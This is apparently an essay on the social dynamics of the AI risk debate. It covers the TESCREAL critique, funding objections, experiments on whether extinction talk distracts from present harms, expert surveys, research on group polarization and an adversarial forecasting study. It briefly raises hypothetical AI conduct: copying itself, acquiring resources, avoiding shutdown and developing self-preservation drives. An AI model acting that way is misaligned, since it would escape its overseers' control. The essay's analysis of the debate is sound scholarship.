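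At a 2023 event with Timnit Gebru, the philosopher and former longtermist Émile Torres explained how the term arose. Truthdig published the transcript as *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* Torres and Gebru were writing a paper on the ideas behind AGI and found that they had to list several movements for almost every person they mentioned. Nick Bostrom, for example, was a transhumanist, had taken part in the extropian movement, had helped found longtermism and ran an institute that shared offices with an effective altruist organisation.

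Gebru and Torres make several claims, some of which could be true without the others. They say that twentieth-century eugenicists developed transhumanism, and that the wish to create superior beings passed from transhumanism into the pursuit of AGI. They say that the seven movements share members, conferences and funders, and have gained great influence over AI companies. According to Torres, doomers and accelerationists want the same future, in which digital beings spread through space, and differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everyone first. Gebru and Torres also say that this vision makes present suffering look unimportant. Torres cites an estimate of 10<sup>58</sup> possible future people, which is vastly more than the 1.3 billion now in severe poverty.

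*The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, says that racism, sexism and other attitudes of the old eugenicists remain widespread in the movement to build AGI, and that talk of "safety" helps the movement avoid accountability.

The best case for the acronym TESCREAL is that it explains what the two camps have in common. Even Brennan, a critic of the acronym, grants this in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*. Yudkowsky and Andreessen both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange and that intelligence should spread to the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections and free speech. Outsiders aren't the only ones who use the label. Torres (2023) notes in *Eugenics in the Twenty-First Century* that Andreessen's Twitter profile included "TESCREAList"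 for a while.

Brennan mainly objects that Torres treats the assumptions behind a debate as beliefs held by everyone in it. An effective altruist can worry about AI without wanting to become superhuman. The label also covers both Yudkowsky, who would halt AI research indefinitely, and Andreessen, who thinks a halt would kill people, so a reader who knows only that someone is a "TESCREAList" can't tell which policy that person supports. Globaia's online guide to Gebru and Torres's 2024 paper in the journal First Monday includes the caveat that not everyone linked to these ideologies accepts all of the views described. The caveat makes the claim about history more defensible but the label less informative about any one person.

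Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two best-known scientists to warn about AI, are a difficulty for the theory. Gebru said at the Truthdig event that neither had originally belonged to the bundle. She connected Hinton's change of mind with his former student Ilya Sutskever, a founder of OpenAI, and Bengio's with conversations with Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. Those contacts may have influenced them. But if talking to someone in the bundle is enough to explain a scientist's opinion, the theory can explain anyone's worry, whether or not their reasons are good.

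Häggström calls the approach "grievance archaeology". He also accuses Gebru and Torres of quoting Hinton's remark that AI replacing humanity is a more serious threat than bias but omitting the end of the sentence, where Hinton said that bias needed urgent attention. Häggström accepts part of their case, agreeing that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic express concern about safety but race ahead regardless, and that people in AI safety long avoided calling for a slowdown because they feared looking like Luddites.

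Where an idea comes from usually doesn't determine whether it is true. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the statistical idea of correlation, which people who despise his politics still use. An idea's origin is more relevant when people accept the idea on trust, or when its history exposes an assumption they had overlooked. If a plan for AGI assumed that more intelligent beings matter more, knowing about eugenics could help a reader notice the assumption and demand a defence of it.

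The four premises about catastrophe contain no such assumption. They also do not rely on trillions of future people, since the deaths of those now alive would be a catastrophe. Häggström has used longtermist arguments himself but now thinks they are a roundabout way to persuade people whose own families would be in danger.

Longtermism matters more when someone proposes to harm people today to make extinction slightly less likely. Torres left the movement partly over this concern, after reading about utopian movements that became violent because they thought paradise justified any means. Brennan replies that effective altruist funders divide their money between present and future people, and that nearly everyone in the movement refuses to follow its arguments to extreme conclusions. But Brennan admits that members find it hard to say what principle they use to decide where to stop. Torres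 has identified a real weakness in the movement's reasoning, regardless of its history.

Brennan thinks the real disagreement about priorities is factual. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance that climate change causes extinction at one in a thousand. Brennan argues that a longtermist who took this seriously would consider drastic measures, such as a temporary ban on aeroplanes, and that longtermists choose AI instead because they think it is more likely to kill everyone. But Brennan also traces Torres's criticism to a "complete rejection of technological progress", citing Torres's calls to halt innovation and economic growth. That may be a reason to dislike Torres's alternative, but it has no bearing on whether eugenicists developed transhumanism.

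### Follow the money

Brennan's essay appeared in Asterisk, a magazine with ties to effective altruism, and some readers will dismiss it for that reason. Many people in the AI debate answer an argument by pointing to who funds it. At the Truthdig event, Gebru said that Anthropic had received hundreds of millions of dollars from effective altruist donors, mostly from Sam Bankman-Fried. She argued that billionaires like a movement that asks them to save humanity because it does not ask them to give up their wealth or treat their workers better. Opponents such as David Sacks attack the same donors from the right, while people in AI safety point out how much AI investors stand to gain from weak regulation.

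These arguments have some force. Someone who cannot check a piece of research has good reason to ask who paid for it, because a funder can influence which questions researchers ask, which results they publish and who has time to talk to journalists. If donors pay for twenty studies of AI takeover and none of software that manages warehouse workers, a reader will get a distorted picture of the risks even if every study is accurate.

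A conflict of interest is a reason to check a claim, because the person might have made it even if it were false. It doesn't show that the claim is false, so the result of the check should count for more than the conflict. A strict rule against interested sources would exclude most of the works discussed here. An AI safety fellowship supported Field's survey. Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the analysis by Swoboda and colleagues, works at the Future of Life Institute. Gebru founded her own institute to counter the influence of large technology companies.

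Readers learn more from checking a paper than from rejecting it. Field reports that only about a tenth of the people he emailed took part, and that reading warnings about AI did not clearly change experts' minds. An advocate would be unlikely to invent that result. Swoboda and colleagues set out their reasoning in premises, so a reader who distrusts the Future of Life Institute can look for a bad one.

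Readers can also check whether people without the same interest reach the same conclusion. Swoboda and colleagues observe that academics, politicians and members of civil society signed the 2023 statement on extinction alongside the executives, and many of them had no AI company to promote. Critics can also get the direction of influence backwards, since donors often give money to people who already agree with them, and an investor may have believed in AI's benefits before buying shares.

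### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Some critics object to the effects of talking about extinction risk from AI, without addressing whether the risk is real. In a June 2023 editorial, Nature urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It argued that such talk encourages countries to race to develop AI and lets a narrow group of executives dominate discussions of regulation. Gebru has objected in more personal terms. She said that when Hinton was asked on CNN about the concerns over language models that she believes Google fired her for, he called them minuscule compared with his own. She also pointed to Kenyan workers who filtered disturbing text for ChatGPT, one of whom said he had lost his family because of the job.

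The distraction argument applies to accelerationists too, because hope, like fear, could distract people. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), a position paper from a European civil society group, criticises the idea that a well-behaved superintelligence will solve our other problems. A government that expected AI to provide unlimited clean energy, for example, might do less about climate change now.

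Swoboda and colleagues break the argument into steps. Talk of existential risk is supposed to increase hype and investment, let executives dominate policy, turn public debate towards the future and lead politicians to legislate for future systems, all of which draws attention away from present harms. They agree that investment rose, with funding for generative AI growing nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. They also note that more money could support work on present problems.

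They say there is no evidence that talk of extinction caused the increase in hype and investment. Gebru's account of the industry provides at least some evidence that it did. After Google bought DeepMind, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI because they were alarmed about who would control AGI. Some of OpenAI's staff, dissatisfied with its approach, later left to found Anthropic. Fear of advanced AI therefore helped create companies that build it. Whether present harms received less attention as a result is a separate question.

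Häggström considers whether AI safety and AI ethics share a fixed pool of attention, so that a gain for one is a loss for the other. Alarm about extinction could instead enlarge the pool by making people more interested in AI's effects generally. Suppose the pool grows from 100 units to 150, with AI ethics rising from 60 to 70 and AI safety from 40 to 80. Ethics has gained 10 units, but its share has fallen from 60% to 47%. There would be more articles about bias, but someone counting seats at a summit could still feel pushed aside, because the number of seats is fixed.

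Häggström published his essay as a book chapter in 2026. In the abstract, he says the perceived conflict rests mostly on misunderstandings. He had expected each field to accuse the other of stealing attention, but found that calls for the other side to be quiet came overwhelmingly from AI ethics. But researchers who think they are losing attention have more reason to complain.

He cites two early studies. Erich Grunewald examined several measures of attention and resources for AI ethics after the open letters of spring 2023 and found a substantial increase over the rest of that year. ChatGPT was spreading at the same time, so the letters may not have caused the increase. In an experiment, Daniel Friedrich found that people who first read about AI safety concerns were more supportive of action on AI ethics problems. *More evidence x risk amplifies action against current AI*, a post announcing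 Friedrich's work, says the experiment was a project for an AI safety course.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest test so far. The two political scientists ran three online experiments in 2024 with a total of 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. They randomly assigned people to read five headlines with short introductions about existential risks from AI, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read none. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the headlines would differ in topic but not in style.

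Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how large their impact would be. The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed the average ratings. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after adjustment for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so without the adjustment three or four could have seemed true by chance.

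| Rating | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 to 5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 to 5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Headlines about extinction made people take existential risks a little more seriously without consistently reducing their concern about present harms. In every group of the third study, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought immediate harms were more likely. Only the fall of 0.42 in the second study favours the distraction claim, and it narrowly missed statistical significance. The third study, which had more participants, found a slight change in the other direction, so the fall was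 probably due to chance.

Hoes used a dismissive label even when announcing this result, summarising it on social media as people putting current threats ahead of "sci-fi doom". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a blog post that welcomes the finding, objects to this summary but adds that her wording makes the finding more credible, since she evidently had no wish to flatter people who worry about extinction. In the University of Zurich's press release, she said in more measured terms that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present ones.

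"Automatically" is a sensible word because the experiments measured opinions just after people had read a few headlines. A participant can rate both kinds of risk higher, but a newspaper editor who runs a story about extinction may have to drop one about a biased welfare system, and a legislature has limited days for hearings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's result is evidence against distraction in individuals but does not settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It contrasts their result with Domínguez Hernández and colleagues' argument that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

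Researchers could measure lawmakers' attention by counting the hearings, bills, grants and enforcement staff devoted to each kind of harm, and by comparing countries or committees that took up extinction risk at different times. They would need to report amounts as well as shares, because in the growing pool of attention Häggström describes, a harm could receive more attention but a smaller share of the total. Until someone does this, critics can reasonably suspect that the extinction debate has crowded out other concerns in government, but they can't cite the public's reactions as proof.

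### Whether experts know the arguments they reject

An expert who dismisses the case for catastrophic risk may have studied it and found a mistake, or may know little more than the labels. Häggström suspects that many AI ethicists lack good counterarguments, because they rarely offer any in public. He therefore looks for psychological causes of their dismissal, including habitual jokes about the Terminator films and a political outlook poorly suited to threats that affect everyone equally. He admits that this is speculation, and it resembles what he dislikes in the TESCREAL argument, which also explains opponents' beliefs by their ideology. Swoboda and colleagues suggest a less personal explanation, that critics have made their case mostly in interviews and opinion pieces, where nobody has to set out premises.

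To measure what experts knew, Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. He received 111 responses, about two-thirds of them from academics. Respondents rated their familiarity with four ideas from AI safety and four from machine learning, from "never heard of it" to "know it well".

Most of Field's respondents knew little about the safety ideas. Some 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, and 58% said the same of "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors). For the basic problem of aligning AI with human values, 33% did. Field's abstract says that only 21% had "heard of" instrumental convergence, but in his detailed results 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Many respondents were also unfamiliar with specialised terms from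 their own field. More than 40% had never heard of, or knew only by name, two standard machine learning ideas, empirical risk minimisation and Markov random fields.

Experts who knew the safety ideas tended to be more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. But the relationships were often weak. Knowing about instrumental convergence had a correlation of 0.23 with rejecting the view that catastrophic risks are overstated, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other.

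Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity rather than disagreement, and *The Economics of p(doom)* repeats this as a finding of his survey. The survey can't show this, because people who are already concerned may be more likely to learn about the subject. The sample also included AI safety researchers, who know their own field's terms and worry more than others. There were very few of them, probably seven, since all their average scores are multiples of one-seventh.

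People can know an argument without knowing the term for it. Most respondents were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, but 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is much of what the term means. Some sceptics also addressed a premise directly in their written comments. One objected that a reading had extended a trend from a few data points and ignored the possibility of a plateau, which is a reasonable challenge to its forecast of AI's capabilities.

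Respondents who read one of the warnings in Field's survey moved slightly towards concern, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. This is only weak evidence against the view that ignorance is the main cause of scepticism, because just 87 people reached that stage, divided among four passages, and they read for only a few minutes. The survey's response rate was also low, and people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply. If so, experts in general may know even less about it than these figures suggest.

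Nobody appears to have tested whether the people most worried about AI risk know the arguments of the other camps. Field found that the most worried respondents were slightly less familiar with machine learning, but he did not ask whether they knew the research on biased algorithms or the economic case for faster development. A fairer study would ask people on every side to write out the argument they reject, then have that argument's supporters judge whether the account was accurate.

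## How disagreement about AI risk can become a conflict of identity

People can understand an argument against their view and still resist it if accepting it would mean leaving a group. Suppose a software engineer reads an essay and comes to think that advanced AI might escape human control. At first she could easily drop the idea. But she wants to discuss it, and most people who want to discuss it agree with her. She joins a forum, makes friends there and later takes a job with one of them. Strangers online call her a doomer. Most new evidence now reaches her through her friends, and when somebody mocks doomers, she feels mocked. If she changed her mind, she would have to explain herself to people she likes and perhaps look for other work.

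An engineer who reads Andreessen's manifesto and adds "e/acc" to his display name can go through the same steps. Each of them started by believing a claim and now also identifies with the group of people who believe it.

As a disagreement becomes a conflict of identity, people come to favour their own group, dislike its rivals, and judge evidence in ways that protect their place in the group. Researchers have mostly studied these tendencies separately, and very little of their work concerns AI.

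### Groups that mean almost nothing

In the 1971 paper *Social categorization and intergroup behaviour*, Tajfel, Billig and colleagues tested how little it takes for people to favour their own group. The participants were boys of 14 and 15. According to Age of the Sage's *Henri Tajfel, experiments*, the 64 boys in the Bristol experiments came from the same school and year, so they already knew one another to some extent.

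The boys guessed how many dots had appeared on a screen, or said whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. The researchers then told each boy privately that he belonged to, say, the "overestimators" or the "Klee group". In fact they had assigned the groups at random. Each boy then divided money between pairs of other boys, knowing their groups but not who they were. He could never give any to himself.

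When the two boys came from different groups, the boys tended to favour their own. Lumen Learning's psychology textbook gives the example of a boy who could award 13 points each to a member of his own group and a member of the other, but instead awards 8 and 3 so that his own group is ahead. According to *Investigating the Evolution of Ingroup Favoritism Using a Minimal Group Interaction Paradigm*, Tajfel's team saw this as the important result because economic self-interest could not explain it. Tajfel and Turner (1979) built a theory of social identity on such findings. They argued that people get part of their self-respect from the groups they belong to, and so want those groups to compare well with others.

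But the boys had little else to base their choices on. *Manufacturing Pessimism* points out that the design prevented them from rewarding merit or need, as people usually do, and that they may have guessed what the experimenters were looking for. Even so, the basic result has held up fairly well. *Minimal Group Effect*, by Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas, describes a 2025 study that found favouritism, to varying degrees, in all 20 countries it covered. It also summarises a 2017 review of more than four decades of experiments. The review found that favouritism was stronger when people thought they had chosen their group, and when experimenters encouraged loyalty or portrayed the other group as immoral. It was weaker when experimenters emphasised equality.

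The AI debate has several of the features that strengthened favouritism. Supporters of e/acc chose their name, as effective altruists did. Andreessen likens slowing AI down to murder, and some of his opponents trace his ideas to eugenics. Tajfel's experiments show how easily people take sides. Schoolboys favoured strangers who supposedly liked the same painter, so people in these camps can probably favour their own side too. But the boys were dividing money, not judging whether something was true, so the experiments don't show that taking sides changes what people believe.

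### Disliking the other side

A person can favour one group without hating another. "Affective polarization" means growing dislike and distrust between groups, rather than growing disagreement about issues. In *Affect, Not Ideology*, Iyengar, Sood and Lelkes (2012) argued that researchers should judge how polarized Americans are by their feelings as well as their opinions. They reported that in 1960, about 5% of Republicans and 4% of Democrats said they would be displeased if their child married a supporter of the other party. In 2010, 49% of Republicans and 33% of Democrats said they would be at least somewhat unhappy. People's policy opinions were only weakly related to their feelings about the other party.

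These feelings can affect decisions that have nothing to do with politics. In *Fear and Loathing across Party Lines*, Iyengar and Westwood (2015) asked Americans to award a scholarship to one of two high school students. When the students supported different parties, about 80% of partisans chose the one from their own, and most did so even when the other student had better grades.

The marriage question may exaggerate the hostility. When a survey mentions only an in-law's party, people may imagine someone who constantly talks about politics. Klar, Krupnikov and Ryan (2018) found that many people are unhappy at the thought of such an in-law, whichever party the in-law supports.

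No one appears to have put questions like these to the camps in the AI debate. Researchers could easily ask people in AI safety, AI ethics and e/acc how warmly they feel towards one another, or have them choose between grant applicants whose affiliations vary at random. They would need to ask about beliefs separately, because people's beliefs about risk don't always predict whom they dislike. A researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% may be good friends with one who puts it at 1%, and may detest someone who shares the 20% estimate but disagrees about whether Anthropic should exist.

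### Arithmetic and gun control

Group loyalty could also change how people read evidence. Identity-protective cognition means judging evidence in ways that protect one's standing in a group. This can serve a person's interests, because one citizen's opinion about gun laws has almost no effect on the law, but she can lose friends over it.

In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (2017), Kahan, Peters and colleagues tested this with an arithmetic problem. They showed 1,111 American adults the results of an imaginary trial of a skin cream and asked whether the cream made rashes better or worse.

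| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

The cream looks effective at a glance because 223 is the largest number. But 75% of the people who used the cream improved, compared with 84% of those who didn't use it, so in this trial the cream did harm. Other participants saw the same numbers as counts of cities where crime had fallen or risen, with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns in public. For about half the participants in each version, the researchers swapped the column headings, which reversed the correct answer.

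Most people got the skin cream problem wrong, but those who were better with numbers got it right more often, whatever their politics. In the gun version, people did better when the correct answer suited their politics. Highly numerate participants were 45 percentage points more likely to find the right answer when it suited their side than when it did not, compared with 25 points among the less numerate.

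Kahan and colleagues concluded that numerate people used their skill selectively, doing the division only when they disliked the quick answer. An experiment with 504 Australian adults extended the idea to figures about the risks of climate change. If the same thing happens in the AI debate, teaching people more about AI could drive the camps further apart, because they would get better at finding fault with each other's evidence.

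Later tests have cast doubt on the part about numeracy. *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (Persson and colleagues, 2021) did not find clear evidence that political bias grew with skill. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) found no such link in a large sample chosen to represent the American population. These results leave open whether people are biased towards their own side, but they undermine the more surprising claim that the best reasoners are the most biased.

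### Reasonable people with different starting points

Kahan's experiment has another weakness, which a larger sample would not fix. Someone who supports gun control usually belongs to a group that supports it, but she also already believes that it reduces crime. A table that contradicts this belief should surprise her, and it is sensible to check surprising results more carefully, so her extra scrutiny need not be an attempt to protect her identity. A physicist who reads that a particle has travelled faster than light will likewise look for an equipment fault, such as a loose cable, before she accepts the result.

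Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2021), in *Rethinking the link between cognitive sophistication and politically motivated reasoning*, tried to separate the effect of group identity from that of prior belief. In three studies they measured people's prior beliefs about the facts and adjusted for them statistically. Political identity still affected how people judged evidence, but its effect was no larger among the more cognitively sophisticated. The effect of prior beliefs tended to grow with sophistication, as one would roughly expect if better reasoners were better at noticing when new evidence conflicts with what they think they know.

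Druckman and McGrath (2019) made a broader version of this argument in a review of research on climate change opinion. They think the evidence fits two theories about equally well. In one, people reject information because they want to reach a particular conclusion. In the other, they want to be accurate but disagree about which sources are credible. The two listeners who heard the same three warnings and ended up with very different views are an example of the second.

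The two theories suggest different remedies. People who are protecting their identities may need a way to change their minds without losing face, while people who distrust the source need a source they trust. Both theories can also be true of one person, since her group may have taught her whom to trust. One researcher may have learned about AI on safety forums and another in a sociology department, and each may reason well from what they learned.

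### How truth-seekers split into camps

In *Scientific Polarization* (2017), O'Connor and Weatherall show mathematically that distrust can produce lasting camps even if nobody is biased towards a conclusion. They had in mind a dispute over Lyme disease, a bacterial infection spread by ticks. Some doctors think it can persist after a short course of antibiotics and treat it for months or years. Most doctors disagree. Both sides want to help patients and can read the same studies, but the mainstream doctors think the minority are quacks, and the minority suspect the mainstream doctors of serving industry.

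In the model, scientists choose between two actions, such as two treatments. Everyone knows that action A works half the time. Action B is slightly better, but the scientists know only that it is either slightly better or slightly worse. Each scientist starts with a random degree of belief that B is better, from 0 to 1. Those above 0.5 try B several times and report their results honestly to everyone. Those below 0.5 use A, so they can learn about B only from others.

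If the scientists trust one another completely, they always end up agreeing, usually on the truth. O'Connor and Weatherall then assume that they trust a colleague less the further that colleague's belief is from their own. Suppose Ian reports a result, E, to Jill. Her confidence that the result is real is

P(E is real) = 1 − min(1, d × m) × (1 − P(E))

Here d is the distance between Jill's and Ian's beliefs, m is how quickly distrust grows with distance, and P(E) is how likely Jill thought the result was before she heard about it. If d is 0, she is certain that the result is real. Once d × m reaches 1, Ian's report does not change her belief. Between these extremes, her new belief is an average of the one she would hold if the result were real and the one she would hold if it were not, weighted by how likely she thinks each case is.

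O'Connor and Weatherall give an example in which action B works either 60% or 40% of the time. Ian's belief that B is the better action is 0.6, and Jill's is 0.3. Ian tries B ten times and it works seven times, which raises his belief to 0.88. If Jill trusted his results completely, her belief would rise to 0.68.

Suppose m is 2. The distance between Ian and Jill is 0.3, so d × m is 0.6. Before hearing from Ian, Jill thought the chance of exactly seven successes was about 0.094. Her confidence in his report is therefore 1 − 0.6 × 0.906, or about 0.46. Her belief would be 0.68 if she were sure the result was real and 0.26 if she were sure it was not, so her new belief is 0.46 × 0.68 + 0.54 × 0.26, or about 0.45. Both moved towards the truth, but the distance between them grew from 0.3 to 0.43, and she will trust his next report less.

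The table continues the example on the assumption that Ian gets seven successes again. It also shows what happens if m is 3.

| | Ian | Jill, full trust (m = 0) | Jill, m = 2 | Jill, m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| After one report | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| After two reports | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.34 |

When m is 2, Jill ends up just above 0.5, so she starts trying B herself and can find out that it works. When m is 3, the first report leaves their beliefs so far apart that she ignores the second report and, as long as Ian remains confident, every later one. She stays wrong permanently, even though Ian never lied to her and she never wanted A to be better.

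Stable camps form when some people are nearly certain of the truth and everyone else's beliefs are too far from theirs for them to be heard. Because beliefs can't be more than 1 apart, this requires m to be above 1. When m is 1.1, only someone whose belief is about 0.08 or lower will ignore a colleague whose belief is 0.99. When m is 2, anyone below about 0.49 will. If m is exactly 1, the group always reaches agreement, but takes two or three times as long as it would with complete trust. Across all the settings that O'Connor and Weatherall tried, half of the simulations ended in stable camps, 40% in agreement on the truth and 10% in agreement on the wrong answer. They warn readers not to take these percentages too seriously, because the results depend on the settings.

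They also tried a version in which scientists whose beliefs are far enough apart treat each other's evidence as a reason to believe the opposite. More scientists then ended up with false beliefs, and the doubters became nearly certain they were right.

Distrust is useful when some people are dishonest. The model includes no companies that publish misleading results, but O'Connor and Weatherall discuss a related model in which scientists do better if they can learn to ignore a biased colleague. Distrust causes problems when scientists treat disagreement itself as the sign of unreliability.

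### What a label would add to the model

Jill responds to what Ian believes. If she responded instead to what people call him, a label could make stable camps more likely in at least two ways.

A factional label could increase m. If "doomer" or "decel" suggests that Ian is a fool or a fanatic, Jill will discount his evidence more steeply than their disagreement alone would justify. In the example, raising m from 2 to 3 was enough to make a temporary gap permanent.

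A label could also make people seem further away than they are. Suppose Jill, still at 0.3, hears from a moderate at 0.5. With m at 2, d × m is 0.4 and she gives his report a good deal of weight. But if the moderate shares a label with people at 0.99 and Jill assumes he agrees with them, she puts the distance at 0.69, which makes d × m 1.38, and she ignores him. Moderates matter in this model because they can persuade people who are too far from the enthusiasts to listen to them. The engineer who puts the risk of catastrophe at 5% might persuade a sceptic to support safety testing, unless the sceptic thinks he expects everybody to die.

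*Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (2018) extends the model to people who hold beliefs about several unrelated questions and distrust those whose beliefs differ from theirs overall. Their beliefs come to cluster, so that a person's answer to one question predicts her answers to the others. This could help explain how a single label comes to stand for positions on extinction, open-source models and Anthropic. Once the clusters exist, the label is a fairly accurate guide to them, and people have more reason to rely on it.

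Models like these show only how something could happen. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018) makes this point about its own finding that people can also become polarized because they want to act like their neighbours. The AI debate also differs from the model in an important way, because Jill could test action B whenever she liked, but nobody can run the development of advanced AI ten times and count the catastrophes. The model also doesn't specify which side of the AI debate Ian represents, so people who worry about AI and people who don't can both imagine themselves as him.

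### Twenty-two people and eight weeks

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports the closest thing to a test of these ideas on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, published it in 2024. In a large tournament the institute ran in 2022, AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events, failed to persuade each other about the risk. The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with a smaller group and more time.

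The method was adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree do research together to find out what divides them. Eleven participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters and two of them experts, who had all put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 below 1%. The other eleven were concerned about AI and included AI safety researchers. Some of them had been recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which has funded both AI safety work and this project. The institute picked people on both sides who seemed likely to cooperate, and paid them by the hour.

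Over eight weeks, the sceptics and the concerned participants read background material, argued on a private forum and made forecasts. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they tried to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant. Moderators stepped in a few times when discussions became combative.

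The main question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This meant extinction, or a collapse that left humanity with fewer than a million people or a tiny economy for at least a million years.

| | Median before | Median after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Persuasion accounted for little of even this small change. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4 that spring. Five sceptics raised their forecasts because they had changed their minds, and four lowered theirs.

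This outcome isn't unusual for the method. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked researchers who had taken part in such projects whether they or their opponents had shifted their beliefs. About 34% said yes, 24% said no and 41% said it was complicated.

### What explained the gap

In a final survey, participants listed the best arguments for each side, and the two groups' lists largely matched, so misunderstanding was not the main problem. Both groups, for example, listed the difficulty of killing everyone as an argument for the sceptics' side. One sceptic's summary of the concerned side's case even included a complaint about the sceptics' "smug dismissiveness".

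The groups also largely agreed about how capable AI will become. The median sceptic saw a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the median concerned participant saw an 88% chance. They differed far more on when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Sceptics thought that important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, or that society might decide not to use the most powerful systems.

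The groups were closest when the researchers asked about a longer period and a wider range of disasters, including the death of half the population and a severe fall in human well-being.

| When AI first causes one of these disasters | Concerned (median) | Sceptics (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not before 3023 | 60% | 70% |

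Much of the dispute was therefore about when the danger would arise, which matters because a danger in 2040 and a danger in 2700 call for very different policies today.

The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers by 2030 would settle part of the disagreement. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of opponents.

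People who think an AI catastrophe is very unlikely can seem stubborn even when they are open to evidence, partly because of simple arithmetic. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% cannot consistently expect to become much more worried. If she thought she had more than a 10% chance of later raising her estimate to 1%, her estimate today should already be above 0.1%.

Rosenberg and colleagues attribute much of the remaining disagreement to differences in worldview. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. Sceptics thought it was the claim that humanity would soon die out after hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group thought it was the claim that humanity would survive alongside something more intelligent than itself.

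One concerned participant said the two sides start from different defaults. Sceptics list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply their probabilities, while concerned people list the things that must go right for it to survive. If disaster requires five steps, each with a 40% chance, the probability that all five happen is about 1%. But if survival depends on five safeguards that each have an 80% chance of working, the probability that at least one fails is about 67%. Both calculations are correct, and a person could find both sets of figures plausible until she compared the answers.

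### Telling identity from worldview

A disagreement that persists after 80 hours of discussion could still come from loyalty to a group rather than a difference in worldview. People's behaviour would help to show which it is. If they are defending a group, they should tend to caricature their opponents, give the group's answer to every question and refuse to say in advance what would change their minds. They should also dislike the other side and reject evidence from it that they would accept from their own. If they have different worldviews, they should be able to state the opposing case fairly and should agree with opponents wherever the two worldviews lead to the same conclusion.

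On most of these counts, the 22 participants look more like people with different worldviews. They could summarise each other's arguments, although the researchers judged this from the survey and did not ask each side to grade the other's summaries. They named events that would change their forecasts. They also did not answer as blocs. Both groups split on whether explosive economic growth would make catastrophe more or less likely, with ten participants saying more, eight saying less and four saying it would make no difference. On one danger, a large fall in well-being because people misuse AI, the median sceptic's forecast was higher than the median concerned participant's, at 4% against 2%.

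Some sceptics didn't accept the label the study gave them. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another put "risk-concerned" in scare quotes because he considered himself concerned too. Someone who felt loyal to a camp would be less likely to object to its name.

*Why They Disagree* traces the dispute between "doomers" and "boomers" over existential risk mainly to different assumptions about cause and effect, such as whether people can design a complex system to behave as they intend. It finds little disagreement about moral values.

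The evidence on trust is harder to interpret. Rosenberg and colleagues estimated how much participants would learn from various events, as a percentage of what they would learn from being told whether the catastrophe will happen.

| Event by 2030 | Value to the median sceptic | Value to the median concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters change their minds | 1.15% | 0.43% |
| AI alignment researchers change their minds | 0% | 2.43% |

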